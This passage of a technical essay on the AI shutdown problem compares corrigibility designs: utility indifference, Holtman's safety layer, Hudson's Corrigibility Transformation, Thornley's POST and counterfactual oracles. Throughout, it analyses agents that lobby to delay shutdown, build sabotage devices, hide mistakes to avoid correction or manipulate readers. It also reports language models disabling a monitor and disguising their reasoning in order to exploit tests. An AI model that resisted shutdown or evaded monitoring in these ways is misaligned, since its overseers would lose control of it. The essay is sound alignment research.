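The *policy counterfactual* replaces "this person has a wristband" in the drinks reward with "this person would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification". That is true of adults and false of everyone else, so the robot can't change it by what it does at the door. Serving someone who looks like an adult now earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and half the customers look like adults, so sorting people by appearance is worth about 0.167. Giving everyone a wristband is worth about 0.163, because it brings no extra drinks reward and more fines. The default policy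 doesn't have to be a good one. Asking everyone for identification would reduce the robot's reward by 1 per person, but the robot only has to calculate what would have happened if it had asked.

This robot decides whom to serve at the bar using its own estimate of each customer's age. It would serve an adult-looking customer without a wristband, so the wristband no longer controls its decisions. If the wristband were a shutdown button, this behavior would defeat the button's purpose.

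The *causal counterfactual* is meant to keep that control. It uses two substitute events, one for each state of the real event. Each substitute must be unriggable and independent of the reward attached to it. Its probability must not exceed the lowest probability the robot could give to the corresponding real state. At least one of the two substitutes must always remain possible. Once one state of the real event is certain whatever the robot does, the substitute for the other state has probability zero, and the robot pursues the goal that people attached to the state that is certain.

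For the robot, the substitutes are "a human checked this person, who is an adult" and "a human checked this person, who is not". The robot earns 1 for serving a drink to a checked adult and loses 1 for serving one to a checked minor, and drinks for unchecked customers don't count. Anyone who still has a wristband after a human check is an adult, so at the bar the robot serves everybody with a wristband. Its drinks reward averages 0.005 whatever it does at the door, so only the fines affect its choice there, and it sorts people by appearance.

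| What the drinks reward depends on | Wristbands by appearance | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The wristband | 0.497 | 0.99 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |

The causal counterfactual has the same structure as Taylor's die, with a rare event that carries all the reward. It works better here because a random check by a human is an ordinary event, after which everyone behaves normally. A shutdown button may have no such ordinary event to stand in for it. The robot could also still make bad bets, since it would risk any amount of its drinks reward on a customer being one of the 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer this effect as a technique in its own right. An agent that receives a constant reward whenever some unriggable event occurs will behave as though the event were impossible and bet against it at any odds.

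Their paper also describes a way to compensate the agent when the button is pressed, called *seamless transition*. When the agent's reward changes from R to R′, it receives a single payment equal to the best it could have expected under R from that point, minus what it now expects under R′. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. They also warn that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the payment from its own code, and suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount it expects under R′ to make the arrangement more stable.

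### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built this kind of compensation into a more complete agent, whose reward function is part of the world and can be damaged or rewritten. If x is the state of the world just after a press, the agent receives

f(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x),

where V is the total future reward that an agent with the given reward function would collect from x, with later rewards discounted.

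Holtman tested this design on a simulated car factory. The agent's reward for each petrol car is 2 before people press a button to stop petrol production and −2 afterwards. Its reward for an electric car is always 1. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay, at some settings for most of the factory's life. With the compensation term f(x), it never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

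Two other versions failed. The 2015 formula uses an expectation conditional on the button not being pressed, but this agent could predict the press with certainty, so the formula required dividing by zero. Holtman's simulator substituted zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied. The second version removed the conditioning but still calculated the compensation from one step before the press. The nine cars from a round of lobbying counted as +18 under one reward function and −18 under the other, so the agent received a bonus of 36 at the press and lobbied to get it sooner. As with the coin, the starting point of the calculation matters as much as the choice between conditioning and intervening.

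Holtman also simulated a gamble in which a small arm pressed the shutdown button if the agent lost. The 2015 agent took the gamble at every probability of winning that he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent with f(x) judged the gamble by its real odds, so it refused below 0.5, was indifferent at 0.5 and accepted above 0.5. But it also ignored the arm, so above 0.5 it caused its own shutdown whenever it lost.

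The proofs require three assumptions:

- Among the agent's best actions there is always one that leaves its reward function intact, and the same holds for agents with R_N or R_S alone.
- The value of a reward doesn't depend on which reward function the agent happens to contain.
- The rest of the world can't detect which reward function the agent contains.

Under these assumptions, Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like an R_N agent before a press and exactly like an R_S agent after it. (R_N here includes a penalty of 10,000 for letting its ability to carry out a shutdown fall below a set level, which deals with some of the subagent problem.)

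Holtman doesn't prove that the agent will leave the button alone. Since the agent is indifferent to a press, any small side benefit can determine whether it interferes. In the simulation, it left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%, and pressed or disabled it when doing so raised output by 1%. Designers would have to make interference difficult. One of Holtman's suggestions is an agent that stops unless it keeps receiving signed messages from a control centre, so that disabling the "button" would require stealing a secret key.

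The design also covers subagents only partly. The agent wouldn't build a production line for petrol cars that nobody could stop, but it might build an unstoppable one for petrol engines, because R_S counts only finished cars. In such cases, Holtman relies on the agent's own incentives, expecting that an advanced agent will usually want to keep control of its subagents.

If the third assumption fails, the agent can exploit the hypothetical used to compute V(R_S, x). It builds a device that sabotages electric-car production when it detects an R_S agent. After a real press, the agent still contains its full reward function, so the device never activates. In the hypothetical the device does activate, which lowers V(R_S, x) and raises the compensation. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early press. Holtman's improved version runs the hypothetical with the agent's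 original reward function physically in place, so the device has nothing to detect. This version needs only an assumption like the first.

Holtman claims that, with the right design measures, the layer meets all five requirements from 2015 and a sixth, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs for shutdown. He later found that an agent could meet all six and still lobby for other reasons. In a comment on a different draft, he described the 2015 formula as a failed attempt and credited Armstrong and his colleagues with a correct design in 2017. That is fair for the switch between goals, but the car factory example shows that much engineering remains even when the switch is correct.

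### An impossibility proof

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that some of these failures are unavoidable. The proof concerns two conditions. *Weak indifference* requires an agent to prefer action A to action B if A has higher expected utility both given shutdown and given no shutdown. An agent that violates this condition may be accepting lower expected utility in both cases to change the probability of shutdown. *Sane pure bets* requires an agent to prefer A to B if both lead to the same probability of shutdown and A has higher expected utility overall.

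The original example involves a war, a courier and bets on the winner, but a commenter restated it with an agent that can look dangerous or safe and can prepare to keep running or to stop. Looking dangerous makes shutdown likely. Mismatched combinations of appearance and preparation carry a penalty of 0.1.

| Action | U if it runs on | U if shut down | Chance of running on | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
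| Look dangerous, prepare to run | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, prepare to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, prepare to stop | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, prepare to run | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer preparing to stop if it looks dangerous and preparing to run if it looks safe. But weak indifference requires it to prefer looking safe and preparing to stop over looking dangerous and preparing to stop, because 0.0 > −0.1 and 1.0 > 0.9. For the same reason, it must prefer looking dangerous and preparing to run over looking safe and preparing to run. These four preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions.

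Replacing the conditional expectations in both conditions with do() does not break the circle. The utilities in the table depend only on the action and on whether shutdown happens, so forcing the outcome leaves them unchanged. An agent that gives equal weight to do(shutdown) and do(no shutdown) values the two natural combinations at 0.5 and the others at 0.4. It chooses an action that is actually worth 0.1 when it could have chosen one worth 0.8. This is a form of Taylor's objection about bad bets, and it applies to any agent that ignores the real probability of shutdown.

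The 2015 agent gives up sane bets in the same way. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, however likely a press is. Holtman's agent would refuse this bet, because its compensation starts from a world in which the press has already happened and the million paperclips are lost. It gives up weak indifference instead, because after betting on a press it has a stake in whether people press. Some of its decisions are also not sane. In the factory, one step before a press that it knew was coming, it stopped production to improve the petrol line, and it never used the improvement.

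Perhaps sane pure bets is the condition to drop. The commenter who translated the example imagines an AI meant to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises their intelligence at once and makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans make shutdown very unlikely, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. The condition compares probabilities of shutdown regardless of how the agent brought them about.

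The commenter proposes choosing the action a that maximises a weighted sum of E[U_N | do(a), do(no shutdown)] and E[U_S | do(a), do(shutdown)], the rule that scores only intervened worlds. This removes one reason for the virus, since the agent no longer gains by making people unwilling to shut it down. But the virus also lets the agent avoid having to persuade people to accept the treatment, which is an advantage even when shutdown is assumed to be impossible.

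The proof shows that any solution to the shutdown problem must violate at least one of the conditions, ideally in a limited and predictable way, but it doesn't rule out a solution. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with three theorems, which show that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

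### Alice, Bob and the radio

In November 2025, a contributor to another online discussion argued that the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment, without giving it a reason to control the switch, was already solved. In his model, Bob and Alice are walking around London. Bob wants to reach Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a radio transmitter with a button. If someone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes so that he expects the same total as before. For example, if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral at that moment, he gets an extra £10.

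The contributor recognised this as Armstrong's utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news, and wondered why people still described the problem as open. Unlike an agent with conditional compensation, Bob has no reason to provoke a press after a setback. Suppose a traffic jam puts him 60 minutes from the bridge instead of 20. If he then provokes Alice into pressing, his compensation is based on 60 minutes, so he gains nothing. The button does not have to calculate the compensation. The designers can write it into Bob's utility function from the start, or an actuary who knows everything that happened can work it out afterwards.

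The model works as a solution to the coin and the arm, but one of its details suggests that it is less convincing as an account of a safe agent. Bob would refuse a route that passes near both the bridge and the cathedral if it took one minute longer, because he expects to lose nothing from a button press. The subagent problem therefore remains. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* sets a stricter target. The agent must also want any agents it creates to respond to the button without manipulating it, and must want the same of any agents that those agents create.

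## Two shutdown proposals of 2025 built on conditional values

Two proposals from 2025 do not use compensation. In each, the agent ranks its actions by what they would be worth if a certain event occurred, and ignores how its actions affect the probability of that event. In Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, the event is the agent's refusal to be shut down. In Elliott Thornley's POST proposal, it is shutdown at a particular time. Both designs use conditioning, as the 2015 formula did, but only Thornley's shares its problem with the coin and the arm.

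### Paying for acceptance at the price of refusal

Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, released the proposal in October 2025 and presented *Corrigibility Transformation* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers changes of goal as well as shutdown, and Hudson calls both of them updates. The designers choose which channels count as legitimate ways to send an update, and then transform the agent's original goal in five steps:

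1. They give the agent a real ability to refuse any update sent through those channels, at no cost. Each action now consists of a base action, such as a move, and a decision to accept or reject.
2. They estimate what each base action would earn in total under the original goal if the agent rejected updates.
3. They pay the agent that estimate whether it rejects or accepts.
4. They add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
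5. They pay as soon as the agent has selected its action, before it carries the action out, and make it care about no later reward.

Write s for the state of the world, a for the base action, and Q for the expected total of future rewards under the original goal, with later rewards discounted. The new reward is

R(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ.

The agent cares only about the immediate reward, but it still takes long-term effects into account because that reward is a forecast. The forecast assumes that an agent with the original goal will also make all the later decisions.

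Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way is a tile that may request a shutdown, and off to one side is a button that disables the tile. If the designers forbid refusals, the agent goes out of its way to press the button. If they pay it for shutting down, it walks back over the tile until a request comes. For some numbers, suppose that the target is worth 32, that each step reduces its value by 5%, that the tile requests a shutdown 90% of the time, and that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 14. With δ = 8, the four options are worth:

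| Route | Response to a request | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reject | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct | Accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first | Reject | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first | Accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown request if one arrives. It earns the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not it is asked to, so it has no reason to provoke a request. The size of δ doesn't affect its choice of route, because the bonus is the same on both.

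Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates through the designated channels had no effect. The original goal must not assign value to its own survival, and other people and machines must respond to the agent's actions, not its goal. Under those conditions, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as an untransformed one would until the first request arrives. The agent also lets people override an action halfway through. Because it receives its reward before it acts, it gains nothing by tampering with its goal or with the estimates that determine that reward.

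### Conditioning on a choice

The agent doesn't manage the news, even though Q is a conditional expectation. Under the 2015 formula, an arm in the coin example that pressed the button on tails removed tails from the average. Q's average covers futures in which the agent refuses the shutdown, so tails stays in and counts as 0. Watching and building the arm are both worth 5, so the agent won't give up any value to build the arm.

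Unlike a press, a refusal is part of the action being evaluated and is not decided by a coin or a programmer. For a fixed state, conditioning on the agent's refusal and intervening to make it refuse lead to the same futures, provided nothing besides the state influences both the choice and the outcome.

That proviso matters when a neural network has to learn Q from experience. If the part of the network that chooses actions tends to refuse when things are going well, and the part that estimates their value doesn't have this information, the network will overestimate the value of refusing. Hudson's recommended set-up reduces this risk by giving both parts the same information and by letting a decision to accept take effect only with some probability, which rises during training. When a decision to accept doesn't take effect, the resulting refusal is unrelated to the agent's prospects, like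 the barometer reading set by a coin toss.

### People who react to a refusal

"Costless" means that refusing carries no penalty in itself for the agent. Refusal can still have consequences, because Q uses the real behaviour of the world, where people whose shutdown request has been refused may well cut the power.

Suppose that an agent's work is worth 10 and that it has made a mistake. If it leaves the mistake visible, people will request a shutdown half the time, and if it refuses, they will cut the power 80% of the time. Hiding the mistake costs 1 and prevents any request. Given refusal, the two actions are worth:

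leave it visible: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 6

hide it: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent would have accepted a request, but it hides the mistake so that nobody has grounds to send one. This is close to Taylor's objection about people who try something else when the button fails.

Hudson's theorem doesn't exclude this behaviour. The agent would hide its mistake even if updates had no effect, because it is avoiding the power cut that would follow a refusal. So it meets the definition of corrigible while deceiving people about whether they should correct it.

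One response is to designate every channel people might use for shutdown, including the power switch, so that an agent that refuses in the hypothetical has no further shutdown to avoid. But the agent must really be able to refuse, so designating the power switch means building an agent that can override it. If training then fails to instil the transformed goal, people have lost their last resort. Hudson has also suggested conditioning on the refusal being *successful*, arguing that success is so likely that the extra condition changes little. If success means that no power cut follows the refusal, leaving the mistake visible is worth 10 again, and the agent leaves it visible. But success depends on more than the agent's choice to refuse, and the agent can make it less likely. It could build an arm that cuts the power on tails, which would make the coin worth 10 instead of 5.

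A milder problem is that the agent has no reason not to prevent updates when doing so has no downside for it. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore advises designers to make disrupting the update channels at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. As with Holtman's agent, a small side benefit could still lead it to prevent updates.

### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the transformation in two simulated grids, using small neural networks that learn both to choose actions and to estimate their value. The first grid has two shutdown tiles. Each has a button that disables it and a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. Only one tile is a designated channel. The agent should disable the other tile, walk to the target, and accept a shutdown from the designated tile if one comes.

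With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, which is nearly every time a request came. An ordinary agent accepted in 6%. An agent that couldn't refuse pressed the designated tile's button in 62.5% of runs, so removing the option to refuse led it to sabotage the channel. The comparison with agents rewarded for accepting shutdown is weaker evidence, because one of them had clearly not learned what its reward favoured. It accepted in only 9% of runs, although it would have received 128 for accepting and only 32 for reaching the target. Longer training might have produced a different result.

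In the second grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every piece of fruit it picks. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents rejected about 95% of updates. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98%, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision, and where fruit was plentiful they picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per test, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. A reward of 64 for accepting an update worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well when it was scarce (74%). Neither grid contained people who might react to a refusal, so the experiments couldn't reveal the incentive to hide mistakes.

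For the ICML version, Hudson added a test on the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model received 64 programming tasks it could pass only by exploiting the tests, along with instructions to do so. According to the prompt, a monitor would read the model's reasoning, and the model's code would not run if the monitor detected the plan to exploit the tests. In one condition, the model could disable the monitor by writing a settings file. In another, it had the same option, but the prompt described its goal as acting as though it would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it.

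| | Cannot disable the monitor | Can disable it | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73% to 1% is large, but the last prompt explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor. It also left out a phrase in the other two prompts that made avoiding detection part of the goal. The results therefore mainly show that these models can follow a description of a transformed goal. No one has yet tested whether training on the transformed reward would give a language model such a goal, and Hudson names this as a next step.

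### No preference about when to shut down

Thornley diagnoses the problem differently. His 2024 theorems suggest that an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes will nearly always care when it is shut down. He proposes POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent may prefer a life with five paperclips to one of equal length with three, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, even if the long one contains a million paperclips.

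"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to lack a preference between lengths, the designers can put it in the same situation many times, reward it less for a length it has already chosen, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing among the lengths at random.

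An agent acting in the world can't choose a length directly. Whatever it does, every length should have some probability, so its options differ in how likely each length is and in what the agent achieves at each. Thornley proves that a POST agent that meets a few further conditions is *neutral*, meaning that it never sacrifices anything to make one length more likely than another. If one option is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent chooses the first.

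In his example, an agent that allows shutdown has a 90% chance of stopping early. It makes 1 paperclip if it stops early and 3 if it doesn't. If it resists, it makes 1 fewer paperclip in either case, but its chance of stopping early falls to 10%. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each case. Allowing shutdown makes more paperclips both if it stops early (1 rather than 0) and if it doesn't (3 rather than 2), so it allows shutdown.

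That rule doesn't settle cases in which one option is better at some lengths and worse at others, as most investments are. Thornley therefore adds conditions that lead to a complete rule. In the notation used for the earlier designs, the agent maximises

V(a) = w₁ × E[U | length 1; a] + w₂ × E[U | length 2; a] + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed in training. An expected-utility maximiser would use the real probability of each length given a instead.

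### Arranging shutdown after bad luck

Fixed weights on conditional values are what allowed the agent in Taylor's paperclip and staple example to gerrymander. The coin and the arm have the same effect here. Suppose there is a 10% chance of shutdown straight after the toss, that the agent earns 10 after heads and 0 after tails if it keeps running, and that it earns nothing if it is shut down. The weights match the normal odds, 0.1 for early shutdown and 0.9 for carrying on. Then

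V(watch) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

V(arm) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If the agent builds the arm, it continues only when the coin lands heads. It actually earns 4.5 on average whether or not it builds the arm, but it would give up almost that much to have one.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news, and gives an example in which the agent resists shutdown after *good* luck. The agent has made $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the result is bad (probability 0.5), it runs until the later of two possible shutdown times without earning any more. If the result is good, it could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first (probability 0.4 for good luck with early shutdown, 0.1 for good luck with late shutdown). Given late shutdown, it expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50. If it first builds a robot that will resist shutdown after a good result, the 0.4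 and 0.1 swap, and it expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ $3.33 given late shutdown. Early shutdown is worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot.

Thornley doubts that this will matter much in practice. The agent has to commit before it hears the news. Once the coin has landed well, late shutdown is worth $5 whether or not the agent resists, so it gains nothing by resisting. Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, building it leaves the agent worse off at both lengths, so the agent doesn't build it. When a commitment is worth making, the agent will choose the kind that uses the fewest resources, even one so conspicuous that people are 99% likely to shut the agent down at once, because the agent ignores that probability. If a commitment that uses few resources is also hard to notice, it will probably be a commitment to shut down at once after all but the very best news,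 which Thornley considers fairly benign.

The point about timing is sound, but the one about cost depends on the numbers. With equal weights, the robot is worth building for anything under about 42 cents. That threshold rises with the stakes, but the cost of committing doesn't have to. A software agent could commit itself with a few lines of code that end its process if an experiment fails. The last defence protects people, but an agent that switches itself off after all but the very best news won't get much work done.

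Conditioning on length causes another problem that doesn't involve commitment. Suppose an agent thinks that if it resisted shutdown and survived, that would show it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. With equal weights, resisting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and allowing shutdown is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent resists, although resisting gives it no extra power. Thornley replies that surviving after *allowing* shutdown would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. The agent would therefore make a feeble attempt, which might raise its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

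### Very unlikely survival

Hudson objects that a POST agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were guaranteed, and argues that this can reduce performance and falls short of corrigibility. Suppose a shutdown command that fails once in a million times is about to arrive. Leaving a factory running is worth 10 if the agent survives to supervise it and −1 if it doesn't, and closing the factory is worth 0. The expected value of leaving it running is almost exactly −1. An agent that gives survival and shutdown equal weight values it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and leaves the factory running.

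The objection applies to a basic part of the design, because Thornley's argument for neutrality requires every trajectory length to have some probability, however small, under every action. The rule then gives even very unlikely lengths their full weight. Estimates for such cases are also unreliable. Hudson notes that if a model conditions on surviving a shutdown button that almost never fails, the remaining possibilities may be bizarre, such as that it is living in a simulation.

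Designers can reduce the damage by giving unlikely lengths small weights, but fixed weights can't adapt when a command arrives. Thornley also allows "shutdown" to mean receiving a particular signal, so an agent that keeps running after the signal has still reached the end of its trajectory. Its utility must then stop accruing at the signal. Otherwise, it could gain more utility at the same trajectory length by making sure the signal didn't stop it.

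Hudson's agent would also leave the factory running, since it plans as though it will refuse the command. Here, though, the agent can actually refuse, and sometimes does in training, so it can base its estimates on experience. When it accepts the update, it adopts the new goal and can then close the factory.

### What each design gives up

Both agents ignore the real chance of shutdown when choosing actions, so both make bad bets. Like the 2015 agent, Hudson's would bet a million paperclips against one that no update will come, however likely an update is. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals, although honest work earns $100 on average and theft only $3. Thornley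 answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have imposed a high "safety tax" on performance. Under Hudson's theorem, that tax is zero, but only until someone requests an update.

POST has an advantage when shutdown is likely, because a POST agent gives some weight to early shutdown and so has a reason to finish something useful soon. Hudson's agent, by contrast, would begin a year-long project the day before a scheduled shutdown.

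The training experiments also tested different things. Thornley and colleagues found in 2025 that their method taught simple agents to choose randomly how long to run. Thornley's proof assumes this random choice and concludes that the agent won't give anything up to run longer. The result therefore supports the assumption directly, but supports the conclusion only if the proof's other conditions hold. Hudson's grid experiments tested the intended behaviour itself, in agents that could have prevented the shutdown.

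Hudson extends the transformation to cover new agents that an agent creates. The extension adds the power to refuse updates on the new agents' behalf and a penalty for creating any that are not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, which nobody has. Thornley's argument is that copying a neutral agent is easy, whereas producing a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for.

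## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Hudson's and Thornley's agents act in the world. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions, but it can still be dangerous because people act on its answers. If the oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read an answer, it can increase that reward by choosing an answer for its effect on their behavior.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box around their oracle is perfect, so it can affect the outside world only through its answers. As a deliberate worst case, they also assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, after which it would get the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give such an output, whatever the question.

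An oracle that never escapes can also gain by steering its readers. Suppose it is rewarded for accuracy and asked what a company's shares will be worth in a week. If it predicts that the shares will be worthless, investors who trust it may desert the company and bankrupt it, which earns the oracle its full reward. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams such a system with a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The oracle may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the world it is supposed to predict.

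### Erasure and scoring

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but an oracle that never received a reward would have no reason to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* occasionally gets a reward for an answer that nobody reads:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle outputs a number, o.
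2. With a small probability ε, a random device triggers an *erasure event*, E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle according to its accuracy.

The payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of F. A common choice is minus the squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². If the answer has no effect on F, the expected score is

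−Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²,

where Var(F) is the variance of F. The oracle can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if o = E(F). Many reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose that a profit will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so that its expectation is 4. If the penalty were the plain error instead of its square, the oracle would do best by answering 0.

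Write I for a variable that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), and its expected value for a given answer is

E(R | o) = ε × E(S(F, o) | E, o).

Since ε is a constant, the oracle maximises the other factor, and its best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. It gains nothing from an answer that persuades people to release it, because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0 when people read the answer, and nobody reads it after an erasure. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) concludes that the oracle lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

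### Why conditioning is safe here

The quantity E(F | E) is a conditional expectation, like the one that led the 2015 shutdown agent to build a mechanical arm. It is harmless in this design because it equals E(F | do(E)). The random device shares no causes with the company's profit, so an erasure gives no evidence about the profit. The erasure also hides the answer, so E(F | E, o) is the same for every o. The oracle can't affect the device, so the erasure is an uninfluenceable event. Everitt and colleagues can therefore draw the design as an intervention with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the first copy but not in the second, and the second determines the reward.

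The two quantities come apart if people decide for themselves whether to read. Suppose that a company earns 10 in a calm quarter and 2 in a crisis, that the two are equally likely, and that reading the oracle's answer has no effect on profit. People read the answer 90% of the time in a crisis and 10% of the time when things are calm. Calm quarters then make up 90% of the unread cases, so

E(F | unread) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

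E(F | do(unread)) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

If someone tells this oracle to predict profit "given that nobody reads this", it will answer 9.2, and most people who see that figure will be in the middle of a crisis.

The oracle could also influence which answers go unread. Suppose people see a headline before deciding whether to read on, and the oracle's reward is 10 minus the squared error for an unread answer and 0 for one that people read. Some companies are stable and always earn 6. Others are volatile and earn 2 or 10 with equal probability, so even the best prediction has a squared error of 16. The oracle's best reward for an unread answer is therefore 10 for a stable company and −6 for a volatile one, so it will write dull headlines about stable companies and alarming ones about volatile companies. This is the same trick as the arm, and it works even though the oracle gets no reward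 for answers that people read. With random erasure, the headline doesn't affect whether the answer counts.

### A company that reacts to its forecast

The oracle predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer, so its prediction can be wrong if people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with fictional companies whose investors and customers respond to the oracle's forecasts. A company that would earn c without a public forecast earns 0.7c + 0.6o after a forecast of o.

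Take a company with c = 6. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would raise it again. The only forecast that comes true once people have read it satisfies

o = 4.2 + 0.6o,

which gives o = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers that people read would give this self-confirming forecast, and 4.5 of the 10.5 would be the forecast's own doing.

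In their 2017 experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profits of 26 such companies. Without a public forecast, the companies' profits ran from 25 down to 0. The network learned only from erasures. Its error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers that people read did not, because under the formula a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 0.3c once people have read it. If each company comes up equally often, this leaves a mean squared error of about 19, however long the training lasts. The experiment clearly shows that the oracle's answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. It provides little evidence about whether the design would restrain a capable oracle, because this network had no means of manipulating anyone.

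How much the gap matters depends on the question. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail without a warning, engineers can use that prediction to repair it in time. Asking whether a new business will succeed is different, because investors will read the answer too. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read an answer, the assumption that they never learn it is plainly false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the oracle has described the wrong world. This objection seems right for business forecasts, but it doesn't apply to warnings.

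The question must also be one that an automated system can settle after an erasure. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the oracle will have nothing to learn from. (Predictions that people request in order to choose an action raise further problems.)

### Oracles that learn from each other

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle would anticipate this, and its answer, E(F | E₁), would include the effect of the second oracle's answer. People wanted to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the value of F when both answers are hidden.

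The company example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that there are two oracles, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and that investors rely on one whenever the other's answer is missing. In 99% of the cases that determine the first oracle's reward, investors have read a forecast from the second, and the reverse is also true. If both oracles settle on the same forecast, it must satisfy

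o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6,

so o ≈ 10.4. This is nearly the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, although neither oracle earns anything when people read its own answer. If a single random draw erases both answers together, each oracle predicts 6.

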